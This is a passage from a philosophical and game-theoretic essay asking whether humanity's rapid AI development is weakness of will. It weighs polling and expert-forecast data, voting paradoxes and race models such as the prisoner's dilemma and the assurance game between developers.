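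The weak-will explanation has a second problem if the state system keeps humanity from governing itself. An agent that cannot control its own parts is not free to follow its judgment. We would not call a smoker weak-willed, for example, if her hand lit cigarettes by itself. Premise 3, which says that humanity is able to develop AI more cautiously, would then be false.

### Ability without decision

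One could still defend premise 3 without premise 1, because Collins argues that unorganized groups have abilities. On her analysis, such a group can produce an outcome if and only if each member can play a part in some pattern of group behavior that would robustly secure that outcome. A mob can storm the Capitol, though no one in it could do so alone. Market participants can standardize the price of milk without thinking about it, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable.

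The word "robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference might all hit the bull's-eye one evening, but they are not able to do so as a group, since in most similar situations at least one would miss. Unused abilities also count. Humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, and nobody would question this if aliens threatened to destroy the planet otherwise. Collins thinks counting unused abilities matters politically, because it stops people from claiming to be unable when they are only unwilling.

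Slowing AI development looks like an ability of this kind, since investors, engineers, officials and customers could each do something that would add up to a slowdown. But weakness of will requires an ability that the agent can exercise by deciding to, as a smoker can put down her cigarette. A group can have an ability in Collins's sense that nobody can exercise by decision. Collins even allows for outcomes that a group can produce only while its members are not aiming at them.

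On her view, humanity cannot decide to slow down because unorganized groups don't make decisions. Everyone on Earth might happen to decide the same thing, but each person would still control only their own decision. Even if they reached agreement by arguing on an internet forum, each would have made up their own mind.

Collins treats conditional commitments as chains of individual decisions, though it is more tempting to see them as joint ones. If one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other says "Then I will", they seem to settle together what both will do. Collins compares this with a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. He hasn't made a joint decision with the driver in front, even if she is watching her mirror and has decided to turn if he does. Exchanging the promises publicly would give both walkers a reason to act, but in Collins's view their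 decisions would still be individual. So if Alder, Birch and Cedar each promised to slow down provided the others did, they would still be three agents, even though the promises might work very well.

Collins also concludes that humanity has no obligations. Obligations guide decisions, so anything that cannot make decisions cannot have them. If a loudspeaker in the sky ordered humanity to halt climate change, anyone listening would naturally feel that they were being asked to do more than they could. Collins thinks each of us has our own obligations instead, and she allows that facts about the group may determine what they are. Ord's question about what humanity should do can therefore still help us work out what particular people and governments should do.

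### Doubts about group agents of any kind

Some philosophers doubt that even a company can reason. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, discusses a committee that votes separately on a candidate's research, teaching and service, and so grants tenure that no member supports. Unlike Quinton, he accepts that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. He also accepts that a group's views can be irrational. But he argues that reasoning takes more than conforming to standards of rationality, which even a thermostat or a pigeon may do. A reasoner notices and corrects faults in its own attitudes, and on a committee only the individual members do this. He thinks a group ends up irrational because its members, who may each be quite rational, failed to think about how their views would combine, and that any blame is theirs.

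Szigeti accepts everything in the table of votes, so it does not refute him. He and Pettit disagree about who is reasoning when the chair spots a contradiction and calls for another vote. Pettit can say that the company is, because the chair acts under its rules and a deputy would have done the same. Szigeti can accept both points and still say that the chair did the reasoning. Talking about the company seems most useful when a failure persists after the people have changed, because a list of individual mistakes then leaves out what the mistakes have in common. The dispute makes little difference for humanity, since Szigeti's view is that no group reasons and Pettit's is that only organized groups do.

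### What is left of premise 1

Read literally, premise 1 is false now but could become true. Humanity would be an agent if people built a body that could speak for everyone, keep its decisions consistent and get them carried out. Until then, a charge of weak will in the strict sense can apply only to a smaller group, such as a company or one of the governments Hernandez Flowerman has in mind.

The as-if reading doesn't require humanity to be a real agent, only to behave roughly like one. Saying that a chess computer wants to protect its queen is useful because the computer keeps protecting it in new positions. Similarly, saying that humanity wants something is useful only if human behavior adjusts to new circumstances roughly as a single agent's would.

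The ozone layer is probably the best case for treating humanity as an agent. Scientists discovered the damage, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and they tightened it as the evidence got worse. Someone who assumed in 1987 that humanity wanted to keep its ozone layer would have predicted the next decade quite well. But the treaty had given governments regular meetings and a procedure for revising their targets, so the prediction was really about a fairly organized group. Governments have no comparable procedure for setting the pace of AI, so knowing that humanity "wants" to be careful may not be enough to predict what happens, just as knowing that the public wants lower taxes and more spending is not enough to predict the budget.

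## Whether humanity has a judgment that it acts against

According to premise 2, humanity judges that, all things considered, it should develop AI more cautiously than it does. Humanity has no procedure for reaching judgments, so some group's opinion has to serve as its judgment. That could be the opinion of most people, experts, AI developers, or an international body such as the United Nations.

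The UN looks like the best candidate for expressing humanity's judgment, because it has a procedure for making collective decisions and almost every country belongs to it. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. But the member states also wanted poorer countries to get more of the technology, and they took no position on how fast companies should build it.

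### What the public says about speed

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

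Other pollsters got similar answers with different wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly" and only 2% "too slowly", even though people could say they were not sure, as 16% did. YouGov (2026) found majorities for the same view in both parties and among independents at the end of May.

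But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and people elsewhere seem more optimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from a Stanford research institute, draws on surveys in more than 30 countries. In most of them, majorities say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, although nervousness is growing. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic, and North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% of its Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample leaned toward educated city-dwellers, and the answers are two years old. Ipsos also asked about benefits rather than speed, and someone can think that AI does more good than harm and still want it to slow down. Still, these results don't support the idea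 that the world as a whole shares the American verdict.

### Wishing for a slower pace and judging it best

Aristotle observed that people can wish for things they cannot bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory, but can choose only what they think is in their own power. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch plainly dislikes where AI is heading. But a pollster who asks him about AI's speed doesn't ask what he would give up to change it, and an all-things-considered judgment has to take that into account.

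Slowing AI development could mean giving up a lot. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% of them put curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. Presumably many of the same people think AI is moving too fast. Those views are consistent, because thinking AI is moving too fast doesn't settle how long a delay in medical research they would accept or which harms they want to prevent. The most common fear in the survey was job loss, shared by 64% of respondents, and a policy that protected truck drivers might do nothing to keep a powerful AI system under control.

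Some people who say AI is moving "too fast" may want faster regulation rather than slower AI development. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Fox News poll in which most voters thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly. Someone with that view could reasonably want companies to slow down or regulators to speed up.

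In another Fox News poll, voters could choose careful development of AI, to manage potential risks to the US, or rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose careful development. This is better evidence for premise 2 than answers to a question about speed alone, because the options mentioned competition with China. But voters didn't have to suppose that care would let China win, and a voter who thinks the US can be careful and still stay ahead wouldn't expect to give anything up by choosing care.

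Poll answers can change a lot when the question includes a price. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling also describes, 37% of respondents supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Because the price was attached to going ahead with AI, the poll doesn't show that support for slowing down would fall as much. A pollster could test that by asking, for example, whether people would accept a two-year delay in new cancer drugs to halve the risk of a catastrophe. If a large majority still said yes, premise 2 would be much better supported.

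### What experts and builders think

Experts know more about AI than most voters, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about an AI catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

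The experts were estimating a risk, not choosing a policy, so their estimates don't show that they think slower progress is best. In an earlier round of the same project, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. An expert who puts the risk at 10% may still favor speed if she expects enormous benefits or thinks a slowdown would only let someone worse take the lead, while another who gives the same number may want a ban.

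The median also hides a wide spread. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. The same paper also asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, but their answers show how much a measure of "expert opinion" could depend on who is invited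 to respond.

Experts also disagree about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it arriving by 2039 and the same chance of it arriving after 2065. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that by the end of 2027 a company will probably prefer to replace all its human researchers with AI, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. These are different milestones, so the forecasts don't flatly contradict each other. Still, two people who agree that the world should slow down three years before machines take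 over AI research could disagree about whether to slow down now.

The people who build AI are perhaps the best informed about how fast it is progressing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much less progress than happened, experts somewhat less, and AI company leaders slightly more. This is a reason to take builders' forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to defer to them about what to do, since they have money at stake and nobody has tested their ethical judgment in the same way.

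Builders also expect far more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic staff and found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees who answered an internal poll. The questions covered AI's capabilities, its adoption and its effects on work, but not whether anyone should slow down, and the staff were not speaking for the company. Some builders did call for a slower pace in 2026, but those were conditional calls from particular people, so they show at most what those people judge best.

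### A majority with no best option

Even if pollsters fixed all these problems and learned exactly how everyone on Earth ranked the options after weighing the drawbacks, there might be no option that humanity judges best.

Imagine that people have three options. They can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, pace themselves under agreed limits, or ban more capable systems altogether. The population divides into three blocs of equal size:

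| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Racers | Race | Pace | Ban |
| 2. Pacers | Pace | Ban | Race |
| 3. Stoppers | Ban | Race | Pace |

Racers want AI's benefits soon and would accept some delay, but not a ban. Pacers want the benefits too, but think racing is so dangerous that even a ban would be better. Stoppers want no advanced AI. If they can't have that, they would rather race than pace, because they think agreed limits would reassure the public and restrain only the most careful companies.

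If the majority chooses between two options at a time, racing beats pacing because racers and stoppers prefer it. Pacing beats a ban with the votes of racers and pacers, but a ban beats racing with the votes of pacers and stoppers. Every option therefore loses to another by two blocs to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they can arise even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

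Whatever humanity does in this example, a majority would prefer something else. If it races, two-thirds of people would prefer a ban. Under a ban, two-thirds would prefer to pace, and if humanity paced, a majority would prefer to race. Racing is therefore not weakness of will here, because a weak-willed agent fails to take an option it judges better, and the majority's preferences don't single out a best option.

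An ordinary poll would not reveal the problem. Pacers and stoppers would both say that AI is developing too fast, so about 67% of people would give that answer, which is close to what AP-NORC found. Yet two-thirds of the same population would rather race than pace, so the poll result is compatible with a majority against moderate slowing. There is no evidence that real opinion looks like this, but a question about speed can't rule it out.

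A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If people first choose between racing and pacing, and then between the winner and a ban, they end up with a ban. If they first choose between pacing and a ban, and then between the winner and racing, they end up racing, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Even a better voting rule might not find humanity's true judgment, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that all such rules have limits. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. Ideally, a rule would work for any rankings people might have, put one option above another whenever everyone does, and compare two options using only how people rank those two. Arrow showed that a rule can meet all these conditions only by making one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. List and Pettit's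 theorem about connected yes-or-no questions is a later, related result.

Groups can get around Arrow's theorem by giving up one of its conditions, but then the choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose that racers are 40% of the population, pacers 35% and stoppers 25%, so that majority preferences still form a cycle. If the option with the most first places wins, humanity should race. If each option gets two points for every first place and one for every second, pacing gets 110 points per 100 people, racing 105 and a ban 85, so humanity should pace. A parliament can settle the matter by adopting a rule in advance. Humanity has not adopted one, so a writer who says what humanity "really" judges best is choosing the rule for it.

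Cycles don't always arise. If more than half of people share a first choice, that option beats every other. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles also disappear when people can place the options along a single line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Racing, pacing and banning seem to form such a line, with pacing in the middle, and only the stoppers don't fit the pattern, because they like pacing least. If pacing were their second choice, it would beat both racing and a ban by two to one, and the majority would have a clear favorite.

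That may be closer to reality. Most people who want a ban would probably accept a slower pace as the next best thing, and anyone defending premise 2 should say so. But people who want a slower pace also have to decide who would set the limits and how strict to make them, and the voters in the Fox News poll split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) as overseers. Split first choices don't prove there is a cycle. But when options differ in more than one way, people's preferences are much less likely to fit a single scale, and a majority for slowing down can split once a bill has to settle those details.

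### Agreement on a minimum

Defenders of premise 2 have a good reply, which is that humanity doesn't need a complete ranking in order to have a judgment. It is enough if nearly everyone agrees on something basic, such as that nobody should build an AI system that nobody can control. Racers, pacers and stoppers could all rank building such a system last. It would then lose unanimously to every other option, and the cycle among the rest wouldn't matter.

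The agreement seems real, at least in the US. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

But people can share this judgment and never knowingly act against it. Suppose Alder's engineers are sure they can control their next model, and Birch's are sure that Alder can't. Both accept the minimum. If Alder goes ahead and loses control, it has made a terrible mistake, but it hasn't acted against its judgment. A man who has sworn never to drive drunk is in a similar position if he drives because he wrongly thinks he is sober, and a breathalyzer would help him more than willpower would.

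Control is also a matter of degree. No engineer can promise that a powerful system will never escape control, so the minimum has to mean something like "don't build a system whose chance of escaping is too high". People who agree on those words may still disagree about how much risk is too high. Racers may accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster in return for curing Alzheimer's, while stoppers may refuse one in a million. A treaty or a law could set a specific limit.

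The minimum therefore works best against a developer that concludes nobody can control its own system and releases it anyway. Even then, one would have to check that the developer hadn't decided the risk was worth taking. The minimum also doesn't yet support premise 2's condemnation of the present pace, because someone who thinks today's systems are controllable can accept the minimum and see no reason to slow down.

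### How other failings pass for weak will

People who say they care about AI risk may do nothing out of ignorance. In the Anthropic survey, the public and the staff mostly agreed about what AI can do today. Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment. But more than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. A worker who ignores the subject because she thinks her job is safe for decades is acting sensibly on a forecast that may be badly wrong, not showing weakness of will. The staff don't have this excuse, because they expect AI to do much more, but many of them may think the benefits justify the pace.

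Disagreement looks like weak will when an observer combines the views of different people. Imagine a country where 60% of people want to slow AI down, 60% want to keep pace with China, and the government chooses to keep pace. If a single person wanted both and believed they conflicted, we could ask which she judged better overall. But as few as 20% of people might hold both views. The rest would then want just one of the two, so the apparent inner conflict would largely be disagreement between citizens.

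Self-deception is the hardest to tell apart from weak will, because the person has good grounds for the judgment she avoids making. Suppose Cedar decides not to release a model if it helps with a dangerous task in more than 5 of 100 trials. The model helps in 8. Cedar's managers review the test, decide that three of the trials were unrealistic, and release the model. They now sincerely believe it is safe, so they aren't weak-willed in Davidson's sense. Holton could still call them weak if their wish to launch produced the new belief.

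Cedar's managers might also be right about the three trials. A single decision won't show whether they were judging the trials fairly or protecting the launch date, but a series of decisions might. If they re-examine every test that Cedar's models fail and never one that the models pass, they are probably protecting the launch date. An outside evaluator could check this by looking for unrealistic trials in a random sample of passed tests too.

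## Incentives and coordination as explanations of the AI race

If Cedar's managers distort their test results to protect a launch date, they are equally at fault whether or not Cedar has competitors. The incentive and coordination explanations start from what each developer gains or loses by slowing down, given what its rivals do, and don't depend on anyone being at fault in this way.

### Two developers and four outcomes

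Suppose Alder and Birch each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting everything it cares about, including safety. Alder's number comes first.

| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch paces, Alder gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Alder does better by racing either way, and so does Birch, so racing is the dominant strategy for both. They both race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome in which both race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

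Neither company is weak-willed here, because the numbers already include everything it cares about.

Now let the companies bear more of the risk of racing, perhaps because courts would make them pay for an accident or because their executives expect to die in one. Racing alone then pays only 2.5:

| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| Alder races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

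If Birch paces, Alder now wants to pace too, because 3 is more than 2.5. If Birch races, Alder still wants to race. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium where both companies pace and another where both race.

What Alder should do depends on how likely it thinks Birch is to pace. Call that probability *p*. Alder's expected payoffs are:

- Pacing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- Racing: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

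Pacing is at least as good for Alder as racing when 1 + 2*p* ≥ 2 + 0.5*p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3. If Alder thinks Birch is equally likely to pace or race, Alder will race, even though both companies would be better off if both paced.

By pacing instead of racing, Alder loses 1 if Birch races and gains 0.5 if Birch paces, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If the payoff for racing alone were 2.9, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. That is still an assurance game, but Alder would need to be nearly certain that Birch would pace, which makes it almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. But companies that bear more of the risk probably also do worse when both race. If the payoff when both race were 1.5 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from two thirds to a half.

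The two companies may also have different payoffs. If racing alone is worth 2.5 to Alder but 4 to Birch, Birch will race whatever Alder does, and Alder, knowing this, will race too. Birch's preference for racing alone is enough to keep both companies racing, so Alder's chief executive may be sincere when she says that she would slow down if others did.

### Who bears the risk

The tables leave out everyone except Alder and Birch. Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who had no part in the decision and get no compensation for it.

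Suppose Alder gains 5 in profit and prestige by racing alone, but creates expected damage of 20 across the world. If Alder bears a twentieth of that damage, its payoff is 5 − 1 = 4, and it is in the prisoner's dilemma. If it bears an eighth, its payoff is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and it is in the assurance game. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and most of the damage falls on bystanders.

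External costs can also cause trouble when the developers face no dilemma. Suppose the market grows so fast that each developer gets 3.5 when both race. Both would then prefer racing over joint pacing. Neither would want the other's restraint enough to offer its own, so a system for verifying restraint would change nothing. Bystanders would still bear the risk. Unlike the coordination explanation, the incentive explanation covers this case.

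*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms mathematically and assumes that a disaster hurts them only by ending their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they counted some of the losses to society. A company can't lose much more than everything it owns, so on profit alone it has no reason to treat a disaster that bankrupts it and kills a million people as worse than one that only bankrupts it.

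Human extinction is a partial exception, because it would kill the executives and shareholders too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call loss of control over a superintelligent AI a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. A developer may therefore have more selfish reason to avoid killing everyone than to avoid, say, helping criminals shut down hospitals in another country, which would harm almost only other people.

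### Winning by cutting safety

Besides choosing between racing and pacing, real developers choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

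A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI first and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth about AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If there are *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε.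 That costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the equilibrium safety level is 1/2, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both had chosen complete safety, it would have been 1/2, and each would still have had an even chance of winning, because neither gains an advantage when both cut safety.

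The formula also shows that more teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. With μ equal to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
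|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about each other's progress makes the race more dangerous. The leader has to cut safety to stay ahead when everyone can see that the top two teams are nearly level, but no team has a special reason to do so when nobody knows who is ahead.

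Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model explains how much safety the teams would give up in a race, but not why they are racing. It assumes that every team has to build an AI, chooses its safety level once, and can't respond to what the others do. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success, so no team can think that extinction is ten times worse than coming second to that rival.

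### How dangerous AI has to be before developers prefer to pause

The race often stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a disaster can be much worse than losing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when this happens. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligent AI destroys everyone, *W* the value of winning safely, and *D* the badness of destruction. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 0 by pausing too and (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* by building, so building is worse when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The risk above which the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game is 10% if destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

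The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because Alder can't lose to a rival that has paused. Arguments about China usually stress how terrible it would be to come second. A worse loss can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that Alder needs more trust in Birch before pausing. Suppose the risk of destruction is 15%, winning is worth 1, destruction is worth −9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is worth −1, Alder should pause once it is about 63% confident that Birch will. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be about 77% confident.

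Much therefore depends on how the people in charge weigh winning against destruction. One commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see it as a chance to live almost forever instead of dying. An elderly executive with this view might accept a risk that most of the public would find insane.

Roussel and colleagues study two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. In their model, two equally capable states that care only about winning, and face little uncertainty about the technology, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times,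 each pauses even if the other races, because the added danger of joining the race outweighs the benefit.

Doubling the uncertainty in this model helps by lowering those cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide who wins. A gap between the states can cause a different problem, in which the leader pauses and the state that is behind takes the chance to race.

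Other papers from 2025 reach similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also finds that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks exceed the benefits of being first. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the countries decide only whether to hurry.

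All of these are models of a single decision, or start from one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is low enough, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, since either would gain by racing. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the firms can get stuck in the one they like less.

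In one of their examples, two firms start level, and pacing forever is worth 0.40, measured against current profits, while racing forever is worth about 0.34. Both firms would therefore rather pace. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival never stops racing, the leader gets 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing.

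Openness has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and his colleagues found. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm that breaks a pacing agreement can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may therefore survive only if the delay is short. The results differ because the teams in the older model can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to punish cheating, which discourages it. Real inspections would probably have both effects, since an inspector who can confirm that Birch has slowed down can probably also tell how far ahead it is.

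### Five conditions for a tragedy

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, asks whether AI development has the same structure as other famous failures of cooperation, such as overgrazing on common land. He looks for five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
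3. Each does better by seeking an advantage, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of a world government or of any reliable way to check compliance.

Conditions 3 and 4 make Alder and Birch's first game a prisoner's dilemma. When both hold, the only equilibrium is for everybody to race. In the assurance game, condition 4 holds but condition 3 doesn't.

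Dasdan thinks that AI development plausibly meets all five conditions. For condition 3, he argues that a developer gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and must keep up to survive if they don't. The need to keep up is convincing, but it also holds in an assurance game. The gain from a decisive lead is what would make this a prisoner's dilemma, and that lead is worth having only if the developer survives it.

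His argument for condition 4 makes this harder to believe. Someone who expects to win might prefer a race to shared restraint, and Dasdan replies that an uncontrolled AI would endanger the winner too. But that danger also makes it less clear that being the only one to race is a good idea. Both conditions can still hold if a developer with no close rivals could be careful, so that only a close race is dangerous. Whether that is true of AI is a factual question that a list of conditions can't settle.

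In a November 2026 revision, Dasdan accepts much of this. He says that he has argued for conditions 3 and 4 only informally, and that if nobody gains by defecting alone, the problem is one of assurance. He also corrects an earlier claim that for racing to be the only equilibrium, everybody must have a dominant reason to race. The case in which Birch is an opportunist and Alder isn't shows why that was wrong.

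Even a real prisoner's dilemma can allow cooperation if the players meet repeatedly. Alder and Birch could agree to pace every year until one of them is caught racing, and to race forever after that. In their prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 1 in the year it cheats and loses 1 in every year after the agreement ends. Dasdan's formula for such agreements implies that if cheating is always caught, this one holds as long as the companies value next year at least half as much as this year. If an inspector catches cheating only one time in four, they have to value next year at least 80% as much.

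Threats of later punishment work only if the parties will deal with each other again. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a personal blog post, argues that overfishing and climate change get easier to solve with time, because the damage becomes visible and countries keep dealing with each other. According to the post, AGI lacks these features and so remains "a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma". The post is right that such threats can't deter a developer that expects to win everything in one move. But the danger to the developer itself can deter it without any later rounds, and some of the damage is already visible, such as the cyberattacks that helped to change Amodei's mind about pacing.

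Dasdan's main illustration is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 were above 4.5 million, despite years of international talks about limiting such weapons. He concedes that one side in a war may be better off without a mutual limit, so condition 4 may not hold. The example shows how fast rivals can build when they are afraid, but frightened rivals also build fast in an assurance game. He also names evidence that would count against his view of AI, such as a verifiable voluntary pause by the major developers that lasted a year or more without any change in incentives, information or institutions.

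### Are the players too idealized?

Hernandez Flowerman, who thinks that governments can be weak-willed, doubts that game theory explains much about why they fail to act. She says that treating a problem as a prisoner's dilemma means assuming perfectly rational players with perfect information, and that behavioral economists have found people cooperating when, according to the theory, they shouldn't.

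This overstates what a prisoner's dilemma requires. Alder can see that racing is the better choice in both columns without knowing anything about Birch or being especially clever. It might not even need to reason about the choice if investors replace any chief executive who falls behind. An assurance game does depend on what the players believe about each other, but they race because they are uncertain about their rivals. Unexpected cooperation also counts less against the view that the AI race is an assurance game, since cooperation is one of that game's equilibria.

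Hernandez Flowerman also objects to the standard game-theoretic account of climate change because it assumes that each country prefers to keep polluting whatever the others do. She cites the philosopher Matthew Kopec, who replies that this is guaranteed only if countries always value more economic output, and that they seem to care about many other things. This is a good objection to a particular set of payoffs, but payoffs can include those other things. For example, a government that worries about losing control of AI may value racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4.

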